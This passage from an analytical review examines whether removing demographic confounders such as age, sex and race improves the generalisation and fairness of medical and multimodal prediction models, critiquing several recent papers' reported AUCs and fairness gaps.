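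The training data came from 12,612 high-risk patients, 56% of whom had an event within a year. The outside tests used 2,638 emergency patients, who were younger and healthier, and 175 patients from MIMIC, a public hospital database. The table shows the AUC of the single-input models with and without the confusion loss.

| AUC | X-ray, ordinary | X-ray, confusion loss | ECG, ordinary | ECG, confusion loss |
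|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospitals, one year | 0.715 | 0.698 | 0.640 | 0.656 |
| Emergency patients, one year | 0.768 | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.724 |
| MIMIC, six months | 0.642 | 0.612 | 0.699 | 0.660 |

If the confusion loss removed a shortcut, the AUC should rise on outside data, but it fell in three of the four outside comparisons. Pi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that removing confounders helps a model generalise, citing AUCs of 0.778 for X-rays and 0.660 for ECGs, although the ordinary ECG model scored higher, at 0.699.

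The results for the combined model are harder to interpret.

| AUC, both inputs | "With Confounder" | "Without Confounder" |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospitals, one year | 0.750 | 0.724 |
| Emergency patients, one year | 0.777 | 0.810 |
| MIMIC, six months | 0.662 | 0.677 |

The paper defines "With Confounder" as the version with both the causal and the confounder components, and "Without Confounder" as the version with only the causal component. By this definition, the component meant to remove age and gender helped at the original hospitals and hurt elsewhere. Removing a shortcut should do the opposite. If the labels instead indicate whether the confounders' influence is present, the results fit that prediction well. It is unclear from the text which interpretation is right.

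The headline AUCs of 0.75, 0.83 and 0.71 also come from different versions and outputs of the model. The 0.75 is from the "With Confounder" version using both inputs, while the 0.83 and 0.71 are from the X-ray-only and ECG-only outputs of the "Without Confounder" version. MIMIC has only about 45 events among 175 patients, which gives the AUC a standard error of roughly 0.05, so none of the differences on MIMIC is reliable.

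One peer reviewer objected that the paper did not systematically evaluate what each component contributes. In their published reply, Pi and colleagues promised detailed ablations in their code repository. They also reported that 21% of patients at the original hospitals were older people, compared with 8% in the emergency department, and that the original group had more men. But the emergency department patients also had different illnesses and far fewer cardiac events, so a change in AUC could have many causes besides age and gender. Age is also a real risk factor for heart disease, so a model that ignored it could well do worse.

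### Separation without labels

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding*, try to separate useful features from shortcuts without any record of what the shortcuts are. Their model, CaMIB, recognises sentiment, humour and sarcasm from video, sound and text. A small network gives every number in the combined features z a value m between 0 and 1 and splits the features into

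z_c = m × z and z_s = (1 − m) × z.

Training makes z_c predict the label and pushes predictions from z_s towards an uninformative guess. The model also adds z_s from other clips to each clip's z_c and must still predict that clip's label. If z_s contained, say, the speaker's gender, this mixing would break the link between gender and sentiment, much as rebalancing does.

Getting gender into z_s is difficult because CaMIB's training rewards predictive features in z_c and penalises them in z_s. A gender cue that predicts sentiment would therefore tend to end up in z_c, the part that is supposed to be causal, leaving mostly noise in z_s. The ablations are consistent with this, because dropping the requirement that z_s be uninformative had the smallest effect of any change. Jiang and colleagues explain that z_s already contained little information about the labels.

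CaMIB performs well on a shifted version of the MOSI sentiment data. It is more accurate than ITHP, a model without causal modules, by about 2 points on the ordinary test and 3.3 points on the shifted one. The larger lead on the shifted test suggests that CaMIB is somewhat more robust, but the two models differ in many ways, and the shift does not involve age or gender.

### Distorting the images

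Image augmentation trains a model on altered copies of its images. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) rotated, slanted, shrank and bent chest X-rays and brain scans to try to disrupt the cues to race, age and sex while keeping the signs of disease recognisable. The method needs no demographic labels. It can also help a model that has already been trained, by averaging its predictions over 12 distorted copies of each new image.

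The distortions hid some attributes much better than others. On X-rays, the AUC for recognising Black patients fell from 0.954 to 0.826, and for patients aged 60 to 80 it fell from 0.795 to 0.581. For sex it fell only from 0.992 to 0.986. The average AUC for detecting radiological findings fell from 0.744 to 0.724.

| Gap in error rate between groups, X-rays | Ordinary training | Augmented training | Relative fall |
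|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.055 | 0.052 | 5% |
| Age | 0.208 | 0.179 | 14% |
| Sex | 0.027 | 0.021 | 22% |

In relative terms, the gap shrank most for sex, which the distortions barely concealed, and least for race, which they concealed fairly well, so hiding the attribute does not seem to explain the smaller gaps. The reductions may be due to chance, because the intervals are wide and overlap almost completely. For sex, the interval ran from −0.009 to 0.063 before augmentation and from −0.014 to 0.055 after it. Some other gaps grew, such as the difference in AUC between age groups, which rose from 0.114 to 0.125.

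On brain scans, the gap between age groups in the error rate for detecting Alzheimer's disease fell by about half (from 0.273 to 0.128), and the gap between the sexes fell by a third. The test set had only 243 scans, and several could come from the same patient. Wang and colleagues also compared their method with balancing, separate models for each group, adversarial training and penalties on differences between groups. No method was consistently best across attributes and measures.

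Augmentation works only if it disrupts the cue more than the sign of disease. A warped X-ray image may still show fluid around a lung, but shrinking the image by a random amount could hide the size of the heart. Similarly, shifting the pitch of each voice recording at random would make gender harder to recognise, but might also erase the emotion the model is supposed to detect.

### Can removal make a diagnosis worse?

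The objection to all these remedies is that age and sex sometimes carry real medical information, as sex does for breast cancer. Yang and colleagues argue that in such cases a model should rely on the attribute as much as its true causal effect warrants, instead of ignoring it.

Their experiments also found drawbacks in tasks where the attribute is not an obvious cause. When models decided whether an X-ray was free of disease, the fairer ones tended to be calibrated less evenly across groups. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk are ill. For age, the correlation between the fairness gap and the calibration gap was −0.85, so models with a smaller fairness gap usually had a larger calibration gap. Fairer models also had lower average precision and F1 scores. Equalising error rates can also cause the levelling down described earlier.

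One reply is that a drop in performance at the original hospital may reflect only the loss of information that holds locally. Yang and colleagues note that race can affect disease indirectly, through income and living conditions, and that this effect can differ between places and periods. A model that learned this effect from patients in Boston may therefore make wrong predictions in Hanoi. They leave the decision to use proxies such as race to the people who deploy the model.

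Another reply is that a clinic can remove the attribute from the image model and add it back openly. If the disease looks the same in both sexes, Bayes' rule gives

odds of disease = strength of the image evidence × odds of disease in the patient's group,

where the strength of the evidence is how many times more common such an image is among the ill than among the healthy. A model trained on balanced data estimates this strength, and the clinic supplies its own rates of disease. With the scan finding from the earlier breast cancer example, which is 20 times as common in people with the disease, a woman's risk is 17% in a clinic where 1 woman in 100 has cancer and 38% where 3 in 100 do. Nobody has to retrain the model, and anyone can see how much the patient's sex contributed.

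This approach requires accurate local rates. It also fails when the same sign means different things in different groups, as slow speech did in the earlier example. In video interviews, by contrast, the gender differences in CFI-V2's scores may come from viewers' stereotypes, so an employer who removes those differences has nothing equivalent to a disease rate to add back.
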